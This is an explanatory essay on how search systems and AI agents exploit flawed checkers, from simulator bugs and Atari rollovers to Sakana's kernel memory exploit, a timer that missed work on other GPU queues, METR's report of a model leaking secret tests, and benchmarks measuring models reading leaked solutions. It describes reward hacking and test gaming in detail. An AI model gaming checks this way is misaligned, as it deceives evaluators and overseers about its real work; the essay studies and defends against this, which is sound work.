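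The rule is exact and correct, but the code is wrong because it tests only eleven of the infinitely many points the rule covers. The result is still a false accept even if the researchers knew their test was an approximation. A finer grid would reject both functions, but it would also leave points untested.

The Kakeya checker avoids this problem because each cube has a finite number of lines, so a program can check them all. A function on an interval has infinitely many values, so a checker has to use a sample or prove something about the values in between. Evaluating a formula eleven times takes less work than checking 775 lines, but it lets false solutions through.

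Even Wei's example of a problem that meets all five conditions may need some care. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Computers usually store positions as rounded decimals, so a practical checker may have to allow tiny overlaps. If a new arrangement beats the record by less than those overlaps could save, the whole improvement may come from overlap.

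In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on three problems and ran about ten experiments on each, lasting from a few hours to two days. He found several short runs better than one long run because he could improve the tests and close unintended loopholes between runs. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. These accounts can both be true, since a checker that runs may take an afternoon to write but much longer to make trustworthy. Bérczi presents his results as algorithms and conjectures, and does not claim to have proved anything.

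### Sixty atoms in one place

The physicists who worked with William Punch on carbon hoped to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow molecule of 60 carbon atoms arranged like the corners of a football's panels. Instead, their energy formula led the search to put every atom at a single point.

A crude model shows how well that arrangement can score. Suppose the formula lowers the energy by one unit for every pair of atoms within bonding distance and has no penalty for overlap. A buckyball has 60 atoms, each bonded to three others, so it has 90 bonds and scores −90. If all 60 atoms are in one place, all 1,770 possible pairs are within bonding distance, and the score is −1,770. The physicists' formula was more refined, but any formula that fails to penalise overlap has the same weakness.

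The physicists noticed the fault immediately because they knew that atoms cannot share a position. A fault that produced a merely unusual structure would have been much harder to spot. A real discovery would also have appeared as a surprisingly low energy, so they could not have distinguished it from a fault by the score alone.

The physicists may have given up too early when they stopped after one patch and a second impossible result. Karl Sims also had to patch his simulator more than once, and his creatures later evolved to swim and walk within the physics he intended. Two errors were not enough to tell how many more were left. But each repair takes experts' time, and the physicists could not know whether the next run would find a new molecule or expose another bug.

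Lehman and colleagues describe two cases in which experts rejected a high-scoring result. In one, an evolutionary algorithm designed a system of lenses that performed twice as well as two designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably the best possible. It met the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In the other, Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The search produced layouts that scored very well by a standard criterion in geology, but an expert saw chaotic heaps of rock that no geologist would take seriously. The code may have been faultless in both cases, but the rules left out things that experts take for granted.

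### Faster code that skipped the work

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes *kernels*, the small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs) and do most of the calculations in modern AI. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a widely used library.

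The checker, which compared the new kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both, looked ideal but had a flaw that the system could exploit. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user found the reason by examining some of the kernels. Sakana then admitted in a statement, which Halfacree quotes, that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised and promised to revise its results.

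The statement does not explain the exploit step by step, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one that fits. The lab runs KernelBench, the collection of test tasks that Sakana used in its later experiments. The evaluation first runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. The new kernel then does nothing, so it runs very fast. The checker reads the kernel's output from the same place in memory, where the correct answer remains, and passes the kernel.

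Sakana's researchers later measured how much such faults mattered. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they removed the flawed tasks. They list nearly 90 flawed tasks.

Some of these flaws were not bugs in the checker's code. One task was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by another matrix. This only requires multiplying each row of the second matrix by one number. The PyTorch version used for comparison did not use this shortcut, and a kernel that did was 51 times faster. In February, Halfacree had listed a 57-fold gain on diagonal matrices among Sakana's biggest successes, so a slow baseline probably explains part of the original claim too.

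Another task ended with a *softmax*, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so its share was always 1 and the answer never depended on the input. A kernel that filled in the 1 was 124 times faster. Its answer was correct, but nobody would need the calculation in practice. The Stanford lab has since changed many of its tasks to remove flaws like these.

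Lange and colleagues still found real improvements. On a new set of tasks with stricter tests, their kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, although some lost their advantage on inputs of other sizes. The company measured these speedups itself, but they are far more believable than the original claim, partly because they are much smaller.

Other teams have had similar trouble. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks at once, but the timer in *CUDA-L1* (2025) initially waited for only one of them. Of the 250 kernels the system produced, 82 moved work to another queue, where the timer did not count it. The apparent overall speed-up was 18-fold. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), the evaluators rejected 14.5% of submissions for exploits. The most common exploit was to calculate with less precise numbers and then convert the result to the required format.

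Wei claims that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions. But Lange and colleagues, who call KernelBench the standard test for kernels written by language models, rejected over 40% of the tasks they examined from it.

### What the successes have in common

The computing time a check needs does not separate the successes from the failures. The positivity test needed eleven evaluations of a formula, and the carbon search needed one energy calculation per candidate. AlphaEvolve's successful searches often spent minutes on a single program. Kernels, which produced both real and false gains, take at least a minute each to compile. These cases give no reason to trust a checker more because it is fast, though slow checks are not inherently safer.

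Whether the code applies the whole rule matters more. In Go and the Kakeya problem, the checker can examine every position or line, and its arithmetic is exact. A second programmer can write another checker in a day or so and see whether the two agree. When a checker samples cases or rounds numbers, its score can differ from the one the full rule would give, and a search for extreme scores tends to find the cases where it does.

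The rule must also make sense for very strange candidates. Winning is the purpose of Go, so a strange position that wins is still a success. Low energy indicates a stable molecule only if the atoms are a physically possible distance apart. A speedup over PyTorch indicates good programming only if the PyTorch version is reasonably fast.

Another difference is how much the candidate can interfere with the checker. A Go move is a point on the board and a Kakeya set is a list of points, so neither can alter its score. A kernel is a program that runs on the same machine as the timer and the stored answer, so it may be able to tamper with them. AlphaEvolve's candidates are also programs, but in mathematics they produce an object that someone else can check on another computer.

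Finally, in the clearest successes, somebody also checked the winning candidates another way. Professionals played the new Go moves, Lean checked one of the Kakeya proofs, and mathematicians read others. This second check can be slow and laborious because few candidates reach it. In the earlier example with ten false accepts for every success, a search over ten million candidates produces about 110 passes. At an hour each, one person could examine them all in three weeks. A checker that accepts some wrong answers can therefore still lead to a discovery, provided the genuine solutions are among the passes.

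A second check helps less when researchers keep only the highest-scoring candidate. If that candidate exploits a bug, they learn about the bug but may never see the legitimate candidates that scored lower, so they have to repair the checker and run the search again. Checking the winners also can't recover good candidates that the checker scored too low, as happened in some Atari games when the score counter rolled over.

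Wei's law plausibly describes what happens once a checker is sound. It is less useful for predicting whether a particular search will succeed, because the low-noise condition is harder to measure beforehand than speed and scale. Fast checks also make exploits more likely, since they let a search try more candidates. Sakana's system had a fast checker and many real improvements to find, but the company announced its results before anyone had examined the best kernels closely enough to notice that some skipped the required computation.

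## Can exploiting a bug count as a discovery?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed the Q*bert bug among their paper's contributions, alongside the finding that a very basic evolution strategy can match a more specialised one. They credited their method with finding bugs that led to "unprecedented high scores". Someone who wanted an agent that completes levels would call a run that exploits the bug a failure. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one to use depends on what one thinks the task was.

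### The code as the rulebook

Chess has rules that exist apart from any chess program, so a program that lets a player capture the king is wrong. An arcade game's manual describes normal play, but only the code determines what happens, and players have always compared the scores the machine shows. On this view, an agent that exploits a bug to score a million points in Q*bert has played extremely well. It has also shown people something true about the game. Lehman and colleagues report that even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play.

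Speedrunning communities usually handle this by keeping separate leaderboards for different categories of run. In an "any%" run, the player only has to reach the end as fast as possible and may generally use any glitch that works with normal controls. A "glitchless" run has to reach the end without glitches. Minecraft, for example, has a popular category called "any% glitchless". Communities also separate live runs from tool-assisted ones, in which the player builds the run frame by frame in an emulator and can go back to correct mistakes. Because a glitch can be allowed in one category and banned in another, players don't have to agree on whether it is "really" part of the game.

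In the glitchless categories, volunteers watch recordings and decide which odd moves are glitches and which are clever uses of the normal rules. The list of forbidden tricks can grow whenever a player finds a new one. A search that produces thousands of runs an hour has no such review unless the researchers add it.

Krakovna and colleagues accept the code-as-rulebook view when Atari games serve only as a benchmark for learning algorithms. In that case, they consider it unimportant whether an agent used a loophole, and even take it as a good sign, because the agent found a new way to reach its objective. This is reasonable for measuring how well an algorithm finds reward. But readers often take a record score to mean that the agent plays well, and they can't tell from a single leaderboard whether the score reflects good play or only success at finding reward.

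### Exploits as bug reports

An exploit can also be a discovery about the software. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging". They argue that the exploits evolution finds reveal faults that would otherwise remain in the simulator, so an exploit can help the research even when it ruins an experiment.

Robert Feldt's aircraft arrester experiment, in which enormous forces overflowed to zero, had the most lasting effect of this kind. According to Lehman and colleagues, it led to theories about using evolution to find bugs and unusual behaviour in software, and to help engineers refine their knowledge of a system's requirements. Others later recognised the work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which uses search for tasks such as generating tests.

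Games companies now look for exploits on purpose. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Electronic Arts on a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a forward to score against the computer-controlled goalie, so they could find shots that the goalie handles badly. The agent had the same buttons and sticks as a human player and could act only on every fifth frame, so that a person could repeat whatever it found.

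In 20 separate runs, ordinary training found only two strategies. Nine agents learned a quick shot from the left of the goal, and eleven learned a backhand from the right. The method was unlikely to find anything else until developers fixed the goalie. The researchers therefore trained agents one after another and gave no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot as an earlier agent's and within two metres of that agent's usual position. Thirty rounds took 48 hours on one PC. Nineteen produced a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time, the threshold for keeping it, but only three of these came from the last eleven rounds.

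The development team recognised six of the strategies in the first results as exploits that human testers had already found. The exploits still worked because the researchers had used an outdated version of the game. So the trial shows that a search can repeat some of the testers' work without supervision, but not that it finds exploits they miss.

It also doesn't separate exploits from good hockey, so a person has to watch each strategy and decide whether the designers would want it. It doesn't reliably show that a repair has worked either, because two series of rounds with different random starting points found somewhat different strategies, and an exploit may be missing from a later series by chance. The agents also exposed a gap in the researchers' own software. Some learned to score without shooting, but the program that recorded earlier strategies had only looked for shots.

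Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, tested several methods on bugs that developers had already reported in two commercial online role-playing games. They set 20 tasks and did not tell the testers where the bugs were. Their system, TITAN, uses a general language model not trained on the games. They compared it with three professional testers and with Wuji, a learning agent rewarded for finishing tasks and reaching new situations.

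| Tester | Known bugs found | Tasks completed | Share of game situations reached, game A / game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 82% | 95% | 72% / 74% |
| Wuji | 45.5% | 82% | 63% / 48% |
| Professional testers | About 18% | 100% | 27% / 41% |

The professionals finished everything but saw much less of the games, which probably explains most of their low detection rate. They were also new to these two games, so the comparison may overstate the software's advantage. (The paper gives the number of bugs as nine, but the percentages fit nine, five and two out of eleven.) TITAN also found four previously unreported bugs, although 30% of its alarms were false.

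*Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) points out that an agent that plays well is not necessarily a good tester. An agent that learns only from the score is rewarded for triggering a bug that adds points, but not one that blocks a door or makes a quest impossible to finish. Exploits are therefore a biased sample of a program's faults. They are still useful, especially to anyone who plans to use the program as a checker, because faults that raise scores do the most damage in a checker.

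If nobody works out what lies behind a high score, however, the exploit is just a wrong result.

### Is this only a problem with simulators?

Someone who counts an exploit as a failed task may still think it unimportant, because real floors and water have no collision bugs, so a robot that cheats in simulation will fail once built. Rudner and Toner leave such cases mostly to engineers, which fits this view.

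Krakovna and colleagues answer this question with the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They grant that such cases can seem amusing and irrelevant to the real world. But they think the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction" that the agent can exploit, and that a bug is only one way such a failure can occur.

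Some notation, which is not theirs, makes the argument easier to follow. Let s be a state of the simulator and f(s) the real situation that it stands for. When the agent takes an action a, the simulator calculates a new state T(s, a), while the real world would change from f(s) to W(f(s), a). The designers rely on the assumption that

f(T(s, a)) = W(f(s), a).

When we use a simulator, we assume that the simulated result of an action matches what the action would really have caused. This assumption may hold in every state the designers tried but fail in others. If a failure raises the score, search will favour the states where it happens.

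This condition can fail with or without a bug. It fails in Feldt's arrester, where the arithmetic was wrong, and when hide-and-seek agents surf on boxes, even though the code there did what the researchers had written it to do. Designers make similar assumptions when there is no simulator, as in the example of the system that manages real traffic. Krakovna and colleagues add that researchers are likely to make more such assumptions as tasks become too complex to think through.

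The traffic system is hypothetical, but Dharna and colleagues also recount an experiment on real hardware that supports the argument. Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from transistors on a physical circuit board. They deliberately left out capacitors, which an oscillator normally needs to keep time. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, and the score was based on two-millisecond samples, each about 50 cycles long.

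One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. Evolution had built a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The physics was real, so it could not be buggy, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that any wave at the output came from the circuit itself.

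The argument is less convincing for the sliding robot. On a real floor it would probably fail to move, and its engineers would notice immediately. An exploit is more serious when it still works after deployment, as it would if a traffic system exploited a fault in the software that measures its success. The radio is an intermediate case. It would have kept working as long as it stayed near the computers, and anyone who tested it only there, with the same short samples, would have kept trusting it.

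### Would it work in another correct version?

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with AlphaGo's move 37 at the good end, and say that there is no objective way to distinguish the good ones from the bad. In many cases, though, it would help to ask whether the result would still hold in another correct implementation of the same rules or physics.

Move 37 is just as strong on a wooden board. The Q*bert exploit presumably wouldn't earn a million points in a version that advanced to the next level properly. The tricks that stopped monsters from firing in a neural network's imitation of Doom failed in the real game, which is the correct implementation in that case.

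A result that looks like a bug can also turn out to be valid. Dharna and colleagues describe how the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that combined lasers, crystals and other parts into simulated experiments with entangled photons, whose properties are linked however far apart they are. He allowed it two crystals, each able to supply a pair of photons with three possible linked states, so he expected entanglement of at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions.

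The program found ten. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which he had not known. The simulator had been correct to allow more than his limit of nine. Several laboratories have since observed some of the effects that the follow-up theory predicted.

Lehman and colleagues recount that Babak Hodjat had a similar surprise while testing the EC-Star system on the *multiplexer* problem. A multiplexer has several data inputs and a few address inputs, and must output the data input that the address selects. EC-Star evolved a solution that the experimenters thought had too few rules to work. They suspected a fault in the scoring, so they ran the solution on every possible input, and it was right each time. It relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules.

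Applying rules in a fixed order can reduce the number needed. For example, a small multiplexer with two address bits and four data bits has 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs. If the rules have to work in any order, it needs eight. For each of the four addresses, one rule outputs 1 if the selected bit is 1, and another outputs 0 if the bit is 0. If the software always uses the first rule that applies, five are enough: the four that output 1, followed by one that outputs 0 whatever the input. If that last rule came first, the output would always be 0, which is wrong for 32 of the 64 inputs.

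Whether Hodjat's solution passes the test depends on what "correct" means for the software that runs the rules. If the documentation specifies a fixed order, as it does for most programming languages, every correct version will give the same answers, and the short solution is better. If the order is just how one program happens to work, the solution may fail on another correct version. Either way, the result is hard to call a false accept, because the solution gave the right output for every input on the system it was built for.

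Lehman and colleagues class the multiplexer as a valid solution, but they list another success under debugging. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. It still reached them by slowly moving its elbow away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this movement until it arrived.

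The bug made the task harder and the arm succeeded anyway, so this was not an exploit. Yet the network might well fail in a corrected simulator. Selection did not act on the signals the network sent to the dead motor, so those signals could swing the arm anywhere once the motor worked.

A fairer comparison would use a second simulator with the same motor disabled, but even that might not give a clear answer. Inertia alone can't turn an arm with a frictionless base, because the base would swing one way as the elbow moved out and the same distance back as the elbow returned. Something, probably friction, must have held the base still during the slow part of the movement. Two simulators could model friction in different but reasonable ways, and the trick might work in only one of them.

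Adrian Thompson's circuit raises a different difficulty. Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because those parts had been influencing it electromagnetically.

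A second chip of the same model is an equally correct implementation, but Thompson's circuit would probably fail on it. A manufacturer who wants to sell thousands would therefore reject the circuit. But it did distinguish the two signals, whereas Bird and Layzell's radio never produced the wave it was supposed to. The circuit would have been enough if Thompson had needed only one detector in one room. Lehman and colleagues accept it as a valid solution, which seems fair for an experiment meant to test what evolution could do with real hardware.

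Surviving the test doesn't make a result a success either. Karl Sims's tall creatures would topple in any accurate physics engine, because the fault was in the rule that rewarded falling. The question also has no answer when the rules don't cover the relevant detail. A second hide-and-seek simulator would allow box surfing if its agents moved like hovering spheres and prevent it if they had legs, and both designs are consistent with the written rules of the game.

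### Eleven hours or more than 270

A disagreement about exploits can greatly change a published measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR expresses the result as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Its definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

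| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what Sol can do. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

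The estimates differ so much partly because the collection has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Suppose, for example, that a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, and that its success rate on 16-hour tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted to the two points, with each doubling of task length as one step, crosses 50% at about 12 hours in the first case and about 141 hours in the second. The second figure is far longer than any task in the example, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

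Counting cheating as success treats the test environment as the whole task, much as an any% leaderboard does. That would be the right choice for measuring how often the model can get past this particular checker. METR wants to measure how much software work a model can do, and stolen answers are poor evidence of that, so its standard method of counting cheating as failure is more sensible. But it may also underestimate the model, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

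Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR therefore relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A glitchless category would have given a more direct answer, but it would have required honest attempts at the tasks on which Sol had cheated.

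## How can a checker be tested before its verdicts are trusted?

Sol had already finished the tasks when METR had to decide what to do about cheating. Designers can look for many faults earlier, before a search exploits them. The effort ranges from adding a few lines to code that runs anyway to hours of work by experts or strong AI models.

### Numbers that cannot be right

A range check flags any value outside the range that the game or the physics allows. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained agents on 61 Atari games and found no genuine reward below −1,000. They advise researchers to watch for rewards below that and ignore them, since they are almost certainly caused by the score counter rolling over.

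This check takes one comparison per reward. It misses rollovers at scores that no agent has reached and exploits that give rewards of ordinary size, such as the endless gems in Montezuma's Revenge.

A total score can also be implausible. Toromanoff and colleagues doubt a published score of 2,311,815 in Atlantis because an agent could hardly earn that much in the 30 minutes supposedly allowed. They also found, by chance, that an emulator bug can trap an agent in BattleZone, where 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. They now stop any game that goes five minutes without a reward, which limits the damage but doesn't fix the bug.

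In a physics simulator, designers can check energy and momentum. At each time step, the program compares the change in a creature's energy with the work its muscles did, minus losses to friction and drag. The simulated spring discussed earlier gains 1% in energy per step at 10 radians per second and 0.01% at 1 radian per second. A limit of 0.1% on unexplained gains would flag the fast spring and pass the slow one.

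A search could then find a solution whose unexplained energy gain per step is just below the limit. A gain of 0.09% per step would still multiply the energy by about 2.5 over 1,000 steps, so the program should also add up the gains over the whole test.

A similar check could have exposed the error in Feldt's aircraft arrester simulator. A 20-tonne aircraft landing at 60 metres a second has 36 million joules of kinetic energy, so stopping it within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 107 kilonewtons. If the simulator reports that the aircraft stopped and that the peak force was zero, one of the two results must be wrong.

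An energy-balance check can miss an impossible movement. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes got their energy from the force the simulator gave them for moving, so the check would have found nothing wrong.

### Repeating actions at random

The standard Atari software is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always give the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions. To counter this, Toromanoff and colleagues use *sticky actions*, which Machado and colleagues had introduced. At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

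A trick that needs ten exact changes of action in a row works with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, and one that needs fifty works about once in 1.8 million attempts.

This stops long memorised sequences, but an exploit may still work if the agent can try again. With 20 independent attempts, the ten-step trick has a 69% chance of working at least once. An agent that watches the screen can also correct its position after an unwanted move. The Q*bert agent, for example, could still trigger its bug in some games despite the random idle moves at the start.

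Sticky actions also make the game harder for agents that don't exploit bugs. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow, then one of the best learning algorithms, with sticky actions and two other stricter rules. On a scale from random play (0%) to the human world record (100%), its median result fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. A lower score under sticky actions therefore doesn't prove that an agent was exploiting a bug.

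### Replaying the winners

Some tests are too slow to run on every candidate but fast enough to run on the winners. The simplest in a physics simulator is to replay the winning behaviour with a shorter time step. A creature that swims by pushing water should cover roughly the same distance at each step size. By contrast, the fast spring's energy over ten seconds grows about 21,000-fold with steps of 0.01 seconds, 148-fold with steps of 0.005 seconds, and 2.7-fold with steps of 0.001 seconds.

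Contacts make the comparison harder. A tiny difference in how a foot lands can decide whether a walker falls over a few seconds later, so a single replay may fail even if the walker exploits no bug. Comparing averages over several starting positions is safer. Some bugs also remain at a shorter time step, including collision code that pushes one object without pushing the other back.

A second physics engine can catch errors in the first engine's collision code, because different programmers wrote its version. Somebody has to rebuild the task in the second engine, which may take days or weeks, and two sound engines can disagree about details such as friction. The rebuilt task may also copy the original designers' omissions, such as the one that allowed box surfing.

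### Leaving a margin between the test points

In mathematics, designers can sometimes repair a checker so that a whole class of false accepts becomes impossible. Take the earlier checker that tested whether a function was positive only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It wrongly accepted

f(x) = (x − 0.05)² − 0.001,

which is negative around 0.05.

The slope of f is 2(x − 0.05), so between 0 and 1 it is never steeper than 1.9. No point is more than 0.05 from a test point. The function can therefore fall by at most

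1.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

between a test point and any point near it. If the checker demands a value above 0.095 at all eleven test points, the function must be positive everywhere in between. It now rejects f, whose value at 0 is only 0.0015.

It also rejects some good functions. For example,

g(x) = (x − 0.05)² + 0.001

has the same slope as f and never falls below 0.001, but its value at 0 is 0.0035, so it fails. A finer grid reduces such false rejects. With test points 0.001 apart, the margin shrinks to 1.9 × 0.0005 = 0.00095, and g passes. The checker now has to evaluate the function 1,001 times, although it could save work by using the fine grid only where the function is close to zero.

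The bound on the slope must hold for the candidate being tested. If the checker assumes a slope of at most 1.9 for every candidate, it will still pass 0.1 − 1,000 sin²(10πx), a slightly raised version of the earlier sine function, although its slope reaches about 31,400. The checker must calculate a safe bound from each candidate's formula, or the designers must allow only candidates for which they have proved one.

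Another option is to allow only functions made of straight lines between the test points. The value anywhere on a straight line lies between the values at its ends, so the original eleven-point test is then complete and needs no margin. But the search then can't find a better function of another shape. Georgiev and colleagues had to reduce problems about functions to a finite number of values in this or a similar way before AlphaEvolve could work on them.

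Exact arithmetic with whole numbers or fractions removes rounding errors, which is one reason the checker for Kakeya sets is so reliable. When a calculation involves square roots or other numbers that can't be written as fractions, *interval arithmetic* stores each number as a lower and an upper bound, and the checker accepts a candidate only if the condition holds for every value between the bounds. In the problem of packing eleven hexagons, such a checker would reject any arrangement that might contain a tiny overlap. It might also reject a valid arrangement in which two hexagons exactly touch, so the search would have to leave small gaps and accept a slightly worse score.

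These methods guarantee only that the arithmetic is right. If the programmer types the wrong inequality, the checker will test that inequality instead of the intended one.

### Testing a checker on altered solutions

A direct way to test a checker is to give it candidates whose correct verdict is known. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tasks for language-model agents, uses this method. The agents work in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a shopping app. The checker compares each action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a human-written solution. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent answered, and uses a language model to judge whether texts are equivalent. It also checks the order and timing of actions.

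The researchers altered the known solutions. Some changes should preserve the verdict, and others should turn a pass into a fail. They ran the checker on both kinds of altered solution and looked for wrong verdicts. The test is quick to repeat after every code change, but, as Froger and colleagues point out, it catches only the behaviours that somebody thought of, and the altered solutions may not resemble what real agents do.

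The Sudoku checker that adds up rows, columns and boxes could pass thousands of tests that each change one digit or swap two, and still accept some incorrect grids. Changing one digit in a correct grid makes the sum of its row differ from 45, so the checker rejects the grid. Swapping two different digits gives at least one row or column the wrong sum, so the checker rejects that grid too. It accepts an incorrect grid only when someone changes several cells so that the differences cancel out in every row, column and box.

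To test their checker, Froger and colleagues labelled 450 real runs by hand. The checker agreed with 98% of the labels. Of the runs it passed, 99% were correct, and it passed 95% of the correct runs. A language model given all the actions and criteria at once agreed with 72% of the labels, and only 53% of the runs it passed were correct.

These percentages imply that about 150 of the 450 runs succeeded and that the better checker wrongly accepted one or two of the 300 failures, or roughly 0.5%. That error rate is excellent here, but on a task where only one run in 1,000 succeeds, the checker would wrongly accept about five runs for every genuine pass.

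Training against a checker can also raise its error rate. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of their checker as a reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to answer some questions with long, meaningless text that looked like code, and the language model inside the checker accepted it. The researchers added a general test of style, which stopped this in later experiments.

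### Planting bugs on purpose

If a test finds no bugs, the checker may be sound or the test may be weak. Designers can help tell which by planting bugs in a copy of the checker and counting how many the test finds. Suppose they plant 20, and the test finds 15 of them along with six bugs they did not know about. The test found three quarters of the planted bugs, so if the unplanted bugs are equally easy to find, there were about eight of those, and about two remain. That assumption is often doubtful, because people tend to plant the kinds of bugs they can imagine.

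Planted bugs can also show how readily an agent exploits a fault. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put them into text versions of games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. The agent could look through a simulated file system, which contained the game's source code with a deliberate logical bug in five games and a hidden solution in thirteen. A program recorded when the agent used either, so no person or language model had to judge its behaviour.

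The researchers tested twelve language models, with five runs of three games in each environment. On average, the models exploited the logical bugs in 34.8% of runs and read the hidden solutions in 12.7%. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited the logical bugs in 28% of runs. The rates for logical bugs ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% for Qwen3.6-plus. Each model had only about 25 runs with such a bug, so a gap of 12 percentage points between two models is a difference of three runs.

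In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five stages, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most of the five models they tested exploited the faults more often as the games got harder. A checker that works on easy tasks may therefore fail on hard ones, where genuine solutions are also rarer. Explicit instructions not to hack reduced the rate of exploitation but did not eliminate it.

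A leak can also be planted in more realistic tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. It adds a folder containing each task's solution and tests, and software that records whether the agent opens them. Five models attempted every task with each of five different instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs that cost about $2,500.

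| Instruction about the leak | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read the contents of this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic of these because designers can't name a leak they don't know about. It cut Sol's rate by more than half, but Gemini's rate went up.

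The researchers call their method "sound but not complete". Every recorded access really happened, but an agent that exploits some other weakness counts as honest, so the measured rates are lower bounds. They also tested four of the models on two other sets of tasks designed to reveal cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in one set and on at most 2% of the tasks in the other, so a low rate on one kind of planted fault is weak evidence about another kind.

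### Auditing the passes

Auditors can also test a checker by reviewing runs it passed, instead of planting faults, to see whether each pass was earned. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 3,810 passing runs from five collections of agent tasks. A program first searched each run for warning signs, such as access to a project's version history. A language model then classified the pass as legitimate or unearned, and a second model challenged that verdict. If the two disagreed, another model decided.

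The auditors counted an unearned pass as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately bypassed the test to affect its grade. Other unearned passes came from a weak checker. For instance, one agent passed even though it put the tests it was asked to write in the wrong file. Intent matters for judging the model, but someone repairing the checker needs to know about both kinds of unearned pass.

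On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks, the auditors found violations on 24% of the tasks that Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of the same tasks for Fable 5. They found violations on 11% of the tasks that the later Fable 5.1 passed and on none that GPT-6 Astra passed. In most violations, the model found the official solution in version history that the designers had left accessible.

The fall in violation rate does not prove that newer models are more honest. The runs came from different set-ups, and version history or the internet may have been easier to reach in some of them. A model that stops copying a solution may also fail the task, which removes that run from the count of passes. This effect seems small for Fable, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

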